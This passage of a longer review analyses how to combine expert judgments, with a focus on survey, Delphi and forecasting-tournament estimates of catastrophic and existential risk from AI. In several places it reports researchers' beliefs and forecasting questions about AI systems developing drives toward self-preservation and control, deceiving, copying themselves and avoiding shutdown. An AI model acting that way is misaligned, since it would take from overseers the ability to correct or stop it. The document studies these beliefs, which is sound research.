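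Bolger and Rowe argue that seed questions mostly reward skill at expressing uncertainty. Someone who knows little but gives sensibly wide ranges can outscore an overconfident specialist. Cooke answers that the weights should reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think calibration on the seed questions fails to carry over to the target questions. Both points have some force. Calibration is much of what the client needs when the task is to say how uncertain a pollutant's toxicity is. But when two camps hold incompatible theories of how molten debris spreads, the client needs to know which theory is right, and good calibration on other quantities is only weak evidence about that. To provide stronger evidence, the seed questions would have to be ones on which the two theories predict different answers.

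### Why a one-off event fits badly

In *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke and Goossens (1999) distinguish a single event, such as rain tomorrow, from a frequency, such as the share of days at 20 °C on which it rains. An expert can give three quantiles for the frequency but only one probability for rain tomorrow, because it will either rain or not.

The classical model has a version for events, in which experts sort many yes-or-no questions into bins labelled 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and the analyst checks how many of the events in each bin happened. All 45 studies in the Delft database used quantiles instead. The bins have no place for the answers near 0 and 1 that define a split panel. Adding more extreme bins would help only with a great many seed questions, because ten questions can barely detect a tenfold error. Suppose an expert gives ten events a probability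 of 0.01 each. The chance that none of them happens is 90% if the expert is right, but still 35% if the true probability is 0.1.

The analyst also can't safely test experts on quantities and then apply the weights to their judgments about an event. Hanea and Nane insist that seed and target questions have the same format, because skill at one task may not transfer to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how strongly quantities depend on each other.

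Analysts can sometimes ask experts about a quantity instead of the event. The experts on the Mark I shell largely agreed on the temperature at which the steel would fail. An analyst could have asked them for quantiles of the shell's highest temperature, using small experiments with spreading melt as seed questions, and then calculated the probability of failure from the answers. This would work only if enough experiments existed and the rival theories predicted different results at that scale. Analysts cannot use this method for an event with no measurable quantity behind it.

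### When experts deserve special trust

Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander are much more sceptical about expert estimates of rare accidents. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017), they review research from several disciplines and conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing "only for well understood local causal mechanisms". They consider three advantages an expert might have over a layperson.

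Experts may have information that other people lack. This helps when past cases resemble the one at hand, but major accidents are too rare to provide many such cases. Even in a study designed around their daily work, insurance underwriters judged the risks of death only slightly better than laypeople did. Experts on rare events also get little feedback, and experience without feedback does not build skill. An engineer who says that a plant will have one serious accident in 100,000 years will never find out whether the figure was right.

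Another possible advantage is a talent for forecasting that does not depend on the subject. Only a track record can identify the people who have it, and nobody has a track record on very rare events.

That leaves an understanding of causes, which can help even in a new situation. Rae and Alexander think it helps most when a few physical laws from a single field determine the outcome, and least when it is unclear what belongs in the model. They contrast the effect of carbon dioxide emissions on global temperature with how governments will respond to climate change. A climate scientist has a clear advantage on the first question but no obvious one on the second.

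They also find no evidence that complicated ways of combining opinions are more accurate than simple averaging. The Delft record is some evidence against this, though mainly about the width of the ranges. Their argument also has a gap, because experts may estimate rare risks better than other people even if there is no evidence that their estimates are accurate. The shuffled panels suggest that some experts are reliably better than their colleagues on quantities in their own field.

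Rae and Alexander's criterion supports trusting the specialists on meltthrough more about how fast hot debris heats steel, and perhaps about how far it flows, than about the probability that the containment fails. This is a reason to break a question into parts before asking experts about it. It helps less with a question that has no precedent, where experts disagree about which causes matter at all. AI forecasters can build a record on short-run questions, but a good record would show skill at forecasting the next few years, and a catastrophe might depend on mechanisms that go untested in those years. In such cases, neither seed scores nor credentials can justify giving one camp nearly all the weight. Rae and Alexander would have the experts describe the mechanisms and the strength of the evidence, and would treat their disagreement as a reason for less confidence in any combined figure.

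## What surveys show about the spread of expert opinion on AI risk

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the pair to show how far prominent researchers disagree. In large surveys, most researchers give a low probability, a sizeable minority give a much higher one, and very few are close to certain of disaster. Their answers are not split between the two extremes as they were in case A12 of the reactor study, where three experts answered 1 and three answered 0. Some evidence does point to two camps, but they differ in how they reason about AI rather than in the probabilities they give.

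### The same question in 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the third survey, held in October 2023 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The 2,778 participants had all published at leading AI venues, and nearly half of them (1,321) gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline specified.

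Kauk (2026) re-examined those answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. They had a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the organisers removed those invited by mistake. The median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers in all, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

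The median doubled in 14 months but the mean rose by only two points, so opinion may have changed less than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump straight from 5% to 10%. If two in every hundred respondents in December 2024 had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median of the pooled answers would have been below 10%.

### One peak and a long tail

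In neither survey could a large group of respondents have been certain of catastrophe. In 2023, only about 5% of answers were above 70%, so at most about 5% were near 100%. At the other end, at least 5% of respondents answered 0%. The standard deviation of 23 points also supports this reading. If 16.2% of respondents had answered 100% and everyone else 0%, the mean would still have been 16.2%, but the standard deviation would have been about 37 points, the highest possible with that mean.

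The quartiles of the later survey are less informative on their own, because answers in the top quarter could be anywhere from 25% to 100%, but the mean limits how many could have been 100%. If every respondent had given the lowest answer their quarter allows (0%, 1%, 10% or 25%), the mean would have been 9%. The actual mean was 18.3%, which is 9.3 points higher. Raising one respondent's answer from 25% to 100% adds 75 points to the total, so at most about 12% of respondents (9.3/75) can have answered 100%. The true share must be smaller, since many people surely gave more than their quarter's minimum.

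Whether the answers have one peak or two also depends on the scale of the graph. The table gives estimates of how densely the December 2024 answers fall in each range. The estimates are rough because many people will have answered exactly 1%, 10% or 25%.

| Range of answers | Share of respondents | Share per percentage point | Share per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | 25% | 25% | Undefined, because the range includes 0 |
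| 1% to 10% | 25% | 2.8% | 25% |
| 10% to 25% | 25% | 1.7% | 63% |
| 25% to 100% | 25% | 0.3% | 42% |

On a linear scale, the answers are densest near zero and become steadily less common towards 100%. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, they are densest between 10% and 25%. A second peak may appear at the low end of a logarithmic graph, because zero has no logarithm and answers of zero must be plotted at some other value. Kauk's graph, for instance, places every answer of 0.1% or less at the low end of the axis.

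That second peak comes partly from how the graph is drawn, but it may also reflect a real group of researchers who think extinction is impossible or nearly so. The closest thing to a split in these surveys is between people who answer practically 0% and people who answer about 10%. We can't easily tell how deep this division is, because a mass survey has no interviewer to check whether someone who wrote 0 meant it.

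Hanania also describes a chart from 2022 in which experts' answers ranged from 0.1% to 100% and were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. This is fair if ratios are what matter, since the highest answer is a thousand times the lowest. But if the spread were exactly even, half the answers would be below about 3%, so on a linear scale most of the experts would appear to agree.

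### Why the mean is three times the median

Ten invented answers reproduce the 2023 results closely: 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is 5%, the mean is 16.3% and the standard deviation is about 24 points. The two most worried respondents account for almost three quarters of the mean. If the most worried respondent answered 20% instead of 80%, the mean would fall to 10.3% and the median would stay at 5%.

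The same answers can produce the headline "researchers put the risk at 5%" if it reports the median and "researchers put the risk at 16%" if it reports the mean. The median better describes a typical respondent, and here, unlike on a split panel, many people gave that answer. The mean is more sensitive to the high estimates of a minority who might be right about a serious danger.

Asking a chatbot for an estimate hides the disagreement among researchers. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 large language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' did. He thinks the models are probably reproducing what is in their training data, including published expert polls, and warns that their answers may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

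### What the wording changes

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods defends the 2023 result by pointing out that the survey used four versions of the question, some with a time limit and one about "extremely bad outcomes". Three had a median of 5% and the other 10%. This is good evidence that small changes in phrasing matter little. But the four versions were similar, and bigger changes in wording can have large effects. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two descriptions sound nearly equivalent, and Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

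The main question also combines two outcomes, extinction and permanent disempowerment. Two researchers who disagree only about whether a comfortable life under the control of machines counts as "severe disempowerment" could give answers of 1% and 40%. Part of the long tail may come from respondents interpreting the question differently in this way.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that, when asked an open question about their main worry, only 3% of researchers named out-of-control AI threatening human existence, behind malicious use (11%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%), among others. This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, since someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can reasonably worry more about a harm that is already happening. But it suggests that many respondents had not been thinking about extinction until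 a survey asked them for a number, and a number produced on the spot probably deserves less trust than one from an expert who has spent a day in an elicitation interview.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* relays the complaint that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts people from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. The complaint is about the choice of subject, but it could also affect the answers if researchers who share it ignore the invitation to take part.

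### Who answers

Nine out of ten invitations went unanswered, so the respondents' average could be far from the field's. If the people who didn't reply to the December 2024 survey would have averaged 5%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6%, compared with the respondents' 18%.

The direction of the bias is unclear. Researchers who already care about AI safety may be more willing to answer questions about it, which would raise the estimates. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and these people could be more or less worried than average. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from.

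However, non-response is unlikely to have concealed a second peak near 100%. People who are certain that AI will destroy humanity have more reason to answer a survey about it than people who find the idea silly. If anything, the surveys probably underrepresent low estimates.

Surveys of self-selected groups show how much estimates can depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% and a median between 40% and 60% among people surveyed before a discussion of the subject at Harvard University. The question was almost the same as the one that gave a median of 5% among researchers, but it added the word "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and was asked more than two years later. In an older survey of 44 people, staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic AI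 risk, gave much higher estimates than the other respondents, according to a commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results*.

Interviews with company insiders also rely on unrepresentative samples. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published conversations with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, one interviewee compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss and another put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it recruited through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

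### Catastrophes short of extinction

Other studies cover smaller disasters, and their figures are much higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. Of the 272 specialists in AI risk recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Of 826 people whose invitations the organisers could track, 163 took part, a response rate of 20%. The other participants nominated themselves or came through professional networks, so their response rate is unknown.

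Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks that they said they knew about. For each, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Assuming governments and companies carried on as they were, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. It was highest, at 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or the design of weapons. The experts thought practical precautions would reduce that figure to 12%.

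The experts agreed fairly well about the typical severity of each risk but disagreed sharply about the probability of the worst outcome. An average severity score can hide this disagreement. Suppose one expert divides 100 points among five severity levels as 0, 20, 60, 20 and 0, and another divides them as 30, 10, 20, 10 and 30. Both average 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the first expert gives catastrophe a 0% chance and the second gives it 30%. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks without historical precedents, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, than about risks with a record, such as cybercrime. Experts still disagreed after three rounds of exchanging reasons.

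These results do not show whether the panel was split. The 95% confidence interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, measures how precisely the study estimated the panel's average, not how far apart the experts were. Depending on how many experts rated that risk (the number ranged from 34 to 163), the interval would fit a standard deviation of anywhere from about 14 to 31 points. A standard deviation of 14 points would mean moderate disagreement, while 31 would mean that many experts gave estimates at or near 0% and some gave very high ones.

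The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked both groups how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters.

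| Survey | Dates | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Saeri and colleagues | September to November 2025 | A million deaths or $100 billion in losses from dangerous capabilities, within five years | Mean 21.5% |
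| Forecasting Research Institute | May to June 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Median 62% |

One person could hold all of these views without contradiction, because they concern different events. The last two events have the same financial threshold, but the Delphi study's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher and its deadline is 20 years earlier. Two people may therefore agree even if a newspaper reports that one puts the "risk of AI catastrophe" at 62% and the other at 1%.

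A median of 62% is also compatible with agreement, a split or anything in between. The same institute asked its panel another question, whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the probability at about 81% or more, and a quarter put it at about 30% or less. The other half fell in between, so the experts disagreed widely but had not split into two extreme groups.

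### Two ways of thinking about AI

Researchers divide more evenly over what to do than over the probability of extinction. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked them which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years; 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower pace and 29% the current pace. Arguments about policy may be one reason the field looks more polarised than its probability estimates are.

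Field looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. Two thirds were academics and about a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5 instead of giving probabilities.

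Respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two groups. On the "controllable tool" view, future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and the catastrophic risks are exaggerated. On the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The safety researchers strongly disagreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, averaging 1.29, while the academics averaged 2.93, close to neutral.

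These are groups of beliefs, not necessarily of people. Beliefs can be correlated without dividing respondents into two types, just as taller people tend to weigh more without forming a separate type. The standard deviation would be 2 if half the respondents strongly agreed with a statement and half strongly disagreed, and 1.41 if they were spread evenly over the five answers. Field's nine statements had standard deviations between 1.03 and 1.32, so the answers to each were less spread out than an even split. Many respondents also held parts of both views. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

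The correlations still matter when combining AI researchers' estimates. People who think of AI as a tool will tend to give low probabilities, all for that same reason. As with the reactor panel, a survey of 1,321 researchers may therefore contain far fewer than 1,321 independent judgements, even though the answers form a continuum.

Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15% thought that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the link may arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about safety. Some of the correlations are also weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with different goals would tend to seek the same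 means, such as self-preservation, accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought the risks overstated. Field also randomly assigned participants one of four short readings, three warning about dangerous technology and one an ordinary news article, and found no clear effect on their opinions. One excerpt is a weak test, but the result gives little reason to expect that sharing information would bring the two sides together.

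*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities. They were divided over whether AI systems that do AI research would set off an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of systems builds a better one faster than the last. This narrower disagreement might be easier to resolve. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AI that improves itself with little human help, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report. About 26% thought such AI already existed, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 3% thought it would never exist.

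In the Cybernews survey, 30% of respondents said it was very plausible that self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% said it was somewhat plausible, and only 8% said it was not at all plausible. The sample is small, and the answers aren't probabilities. The disagreement over whether self-improving AI already exists should be easier to resolve, because it concerns the present. Researchers could agree on how much human help counts as "little", measure how much today's systems need, and see whether they still disagree.

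## Forecasting tournaments and structured debate on AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies in which participants had to defend their estimates of AI risk to people who disagreed, which surveys don't require. In 2022 it held a tournament for specialists and superforecasters. In 2023 it brought together 11 people who feared an AI catastrophe and 11 who thought one very unlikely, and spent two months trying to find out why they disagreed. Neither study brought the two sides much closer together.

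### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These numbers are probably swapped, since 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI. Only about 30 of the experts answered as AI specialists.

The participants worked in teams over four stages to refine their forecasts and the reasons for them. Each team wrote a summary of its members' main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

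Accuracy is harder to reward when nobody will know the answer until 2100. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict other forecasters' answers and score better the closer they get. This is meant to encourage careful reasoning, since forecasters who expect it from the others should do best by reasoning carefully themselves. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions whose answers later became known. Forecasters who used it were as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. However, forecasters who share a mistaken assumption will also predict each other well, and on questions about 2100 they have no known outcome that would reveal the mistake.

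The median forecasts for AI at the end of the tournament were as follows.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive ("extinction") | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years ("catastrophe") | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
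| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

People often misquote these figures. The tournament also asked about extinction from all causes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports medians of 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts for that question. Quoting the 6% as the experts' estimate for AI doubles the correct figure of 3%. An online post, *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, incorrectly gives the AI experts' median as 3.9%.

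The superforecasters thought that by 2100 AI was about half as likely as nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity (2.13% against 4%), but about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Many of the teams' arguments for a low risk of extinction were about how hard it would be to kill everyone. Teams argued, for example, that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Participants who thought the risk was higher answered that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies not yet invented, and might need to succeed only once.

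### Why discussion changed so little

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead the two groups to converge on good estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

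They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when there was less risk of being proved wrong. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This isn't strong evidence of bias, because someone who thinks that only much more powerful AI will be dangerous should forecast this way. The same participants also overestimated how worried other forecasters were, which is better evidence of poor judgement, though not of poor judgement about AI.

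The reciprocal scoring results give the superforecasters limited support at best. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction. Among the AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all of them, but that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters were better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. They may simply know how their friends think, since they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

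Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully) would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and six times with it. The comparison is rough because the wording of the question also changed, but most of the disagreement was evidently about what would happen once such AI existed.

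### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

After the tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not engaged properly with the case for AI risk. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and a journal version was published as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

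The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants. The organisers therefore selected people who disagreed, which was a sensible way to study the disagreement.

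The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below a million. The participants read background material, argued on an online forum, and met in pairs on video calls every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

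| | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The two groups' estimates did not overlap at the start or at the end. Combining them raises a problem similar to the one with the reactor shell panel, although the split here was different because nobody's estimate was close to 100%. The equal-weight average of the 22 final estimates is about 12%, while the median is 2.2%, halfway between the highest estimate among the sceptics and the lowest among the concerned participants. Both figures depend on the organisers having invited equal numbers from each side.

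The debate caused little of even the small change in the medians. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, just before the project started. Only one of the six cited something like a new argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

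The two groups still disagreed when the question allowed for many survivors. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the medians were 1% and 32%.

Rosenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that the groups disagreed mainly because they misunderstood each other. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments for both sides, and each group's account of the other's case largely matched what the other group had written. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed one important exception. The concerned group's own list began with the claim that survival would require many things to go right, but the sceptics' account of that group's case left this out.

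This omission may matter a great deal, because the sceptics made the reverse argument, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, and each has a probability of 0.3 given the ones before it, the risk is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. If survival instead requires five safeguards to hold, and each has a 0.95 chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. These probabilities are invented and none is extreme, yet the results are close to the two groups' medians. Two people who agree on all the facts could still differ a hundredfold in their risk estimates if they disagree about which description fits.

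### The questions expected to move them

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change people's estimates of the long-run risk. The organisers turned 33 of them into forecasting questions that took about ten minutes each, and asked participants to spend longer on the four most promising. For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was and the risk of catastrophe if it happened.

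One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would affect their views. The concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if several more years of progress produced no such finding. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

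A sceptic who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect to become much more worried. If they thought there was a 20% chance that a test would raise their estimate to 1%, their present estimate would have to be at least 0.2%. Their continued disagreement therefore does not show that the two sides were too stubborn to respond to evidence.

Similarly, two people can't expect a test to bring their estimates closer together if they agree on how likely each result is and the same person will have the higher estimate either way. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned person at 25% both think a test has a 20% chance of finding a dangerous capability. If it finds one, the sceptic will move to 0.4% and the concerned person to 45%, a gap of 44.6 points. If it doesn't, they will move to 0.025% and 20%, a gap of about 20 points. Weighted by the chance of each result, the average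 gap is 24.9 points, the same as before the test.

The two sides can expect to converge if they disagree about what the test will find. Suppose the sceptic gives the alarming result a 10% chance, and would move to a risk estimate of 0.55% after it or 0.05% without it. The concerned person gives it a 40% chance, and would move to 34% or 19%. An observer who gives it a 25% chance, midway between the two, should expect the gap between their risk estimates to fall from 24.9 percentage points to 22.6. The most useful questions are therefore those on which the two sides make clearly different short-run predictions. The participants found few of these. For example, the superforecasters in the tournament expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, a small difference for groups who disagreed so much about extinction.

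The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Popular topics, such as the effect of AI on the economy over the next few years, were poor cruxes for both groups. Participants in each group said that they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. This is reasonable if the peers are well informed, but it could also keep a whole group from updating its views because everyone is waiting for someone else to do so first.

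Another limit of the method is that participants could interpret the same question differently. Someone who fears AI may read "an AI resists being shut down" as a system defying a powerful government, while someone who doesn't may imagine a technicality that barely satisfies the wording. The organisers also did not ask what people would believe if several cruxes happened together, so the 5% figure for one question does not show what effect the whole set might have by 2030.

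### Differences that remained

The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with sceptics putting the probability at 90% and concerned participants at 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. But the groups differed widely on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median estimate of 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned participants.

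These answers suggest that much of the disagreement was about speed. But they are hard to take literally, since several participants said they had little confidence in forecasts even for 2100. The thousand-year question also covered milder outcomes as well as extinction, so two people could both answer 35% while expecting very different things.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to broader differences in how people think about the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

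A reader who commented on the institute's summary offered a less psychological explanation. Nothing like an AI catastrophe has happened before, so a sceptic can point to history, while anyone who expects one has to give a theory of why the future will be different. This seems right, but another commenter replied that the need for a theory does not make the theory more likely to be true, since long arguments about the future usually fail. Neither could say how often such arguments fail when they are about new technologies, which they would need to know.

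It is unclear whether the lack of convergence was unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Scientists in these collaborations can often run an experiment together, whereas the AI participants could only exchange arguments and forecasts, so one would expect their beliefs to change less.

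### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports almost no difference in overall accuracy between the superforecasters and the experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance.

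Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

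However, both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
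| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' probabilities were two to four times as high on each question, but all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved. Counted as a single surprise, the outcomes favour the experts by a factor of about three. If they were independent, the factor would be about 65.

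The experts' advantage may also reflect general optimism about technology rather than special understanding of AI. They were further off than the superforecasters about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Expecting fast progress made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, which probably explains why the two groups' overall scores were level.

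The correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of each long-run risk was close to zero. The accuracy scores are therefore no reason to prefer either side's estimate of extinction, although they are a modest reason to trust the AI experts more on how fast AI will advance. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

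### Whether governments should use the probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all such estimates. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that the estimates are guesses that look like measurements. When they reissued the essay more than two years later, they wrote in a preface that the latest estimates were no more rigorous. They do not object to forecasting in general or to research on AI forecasts, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

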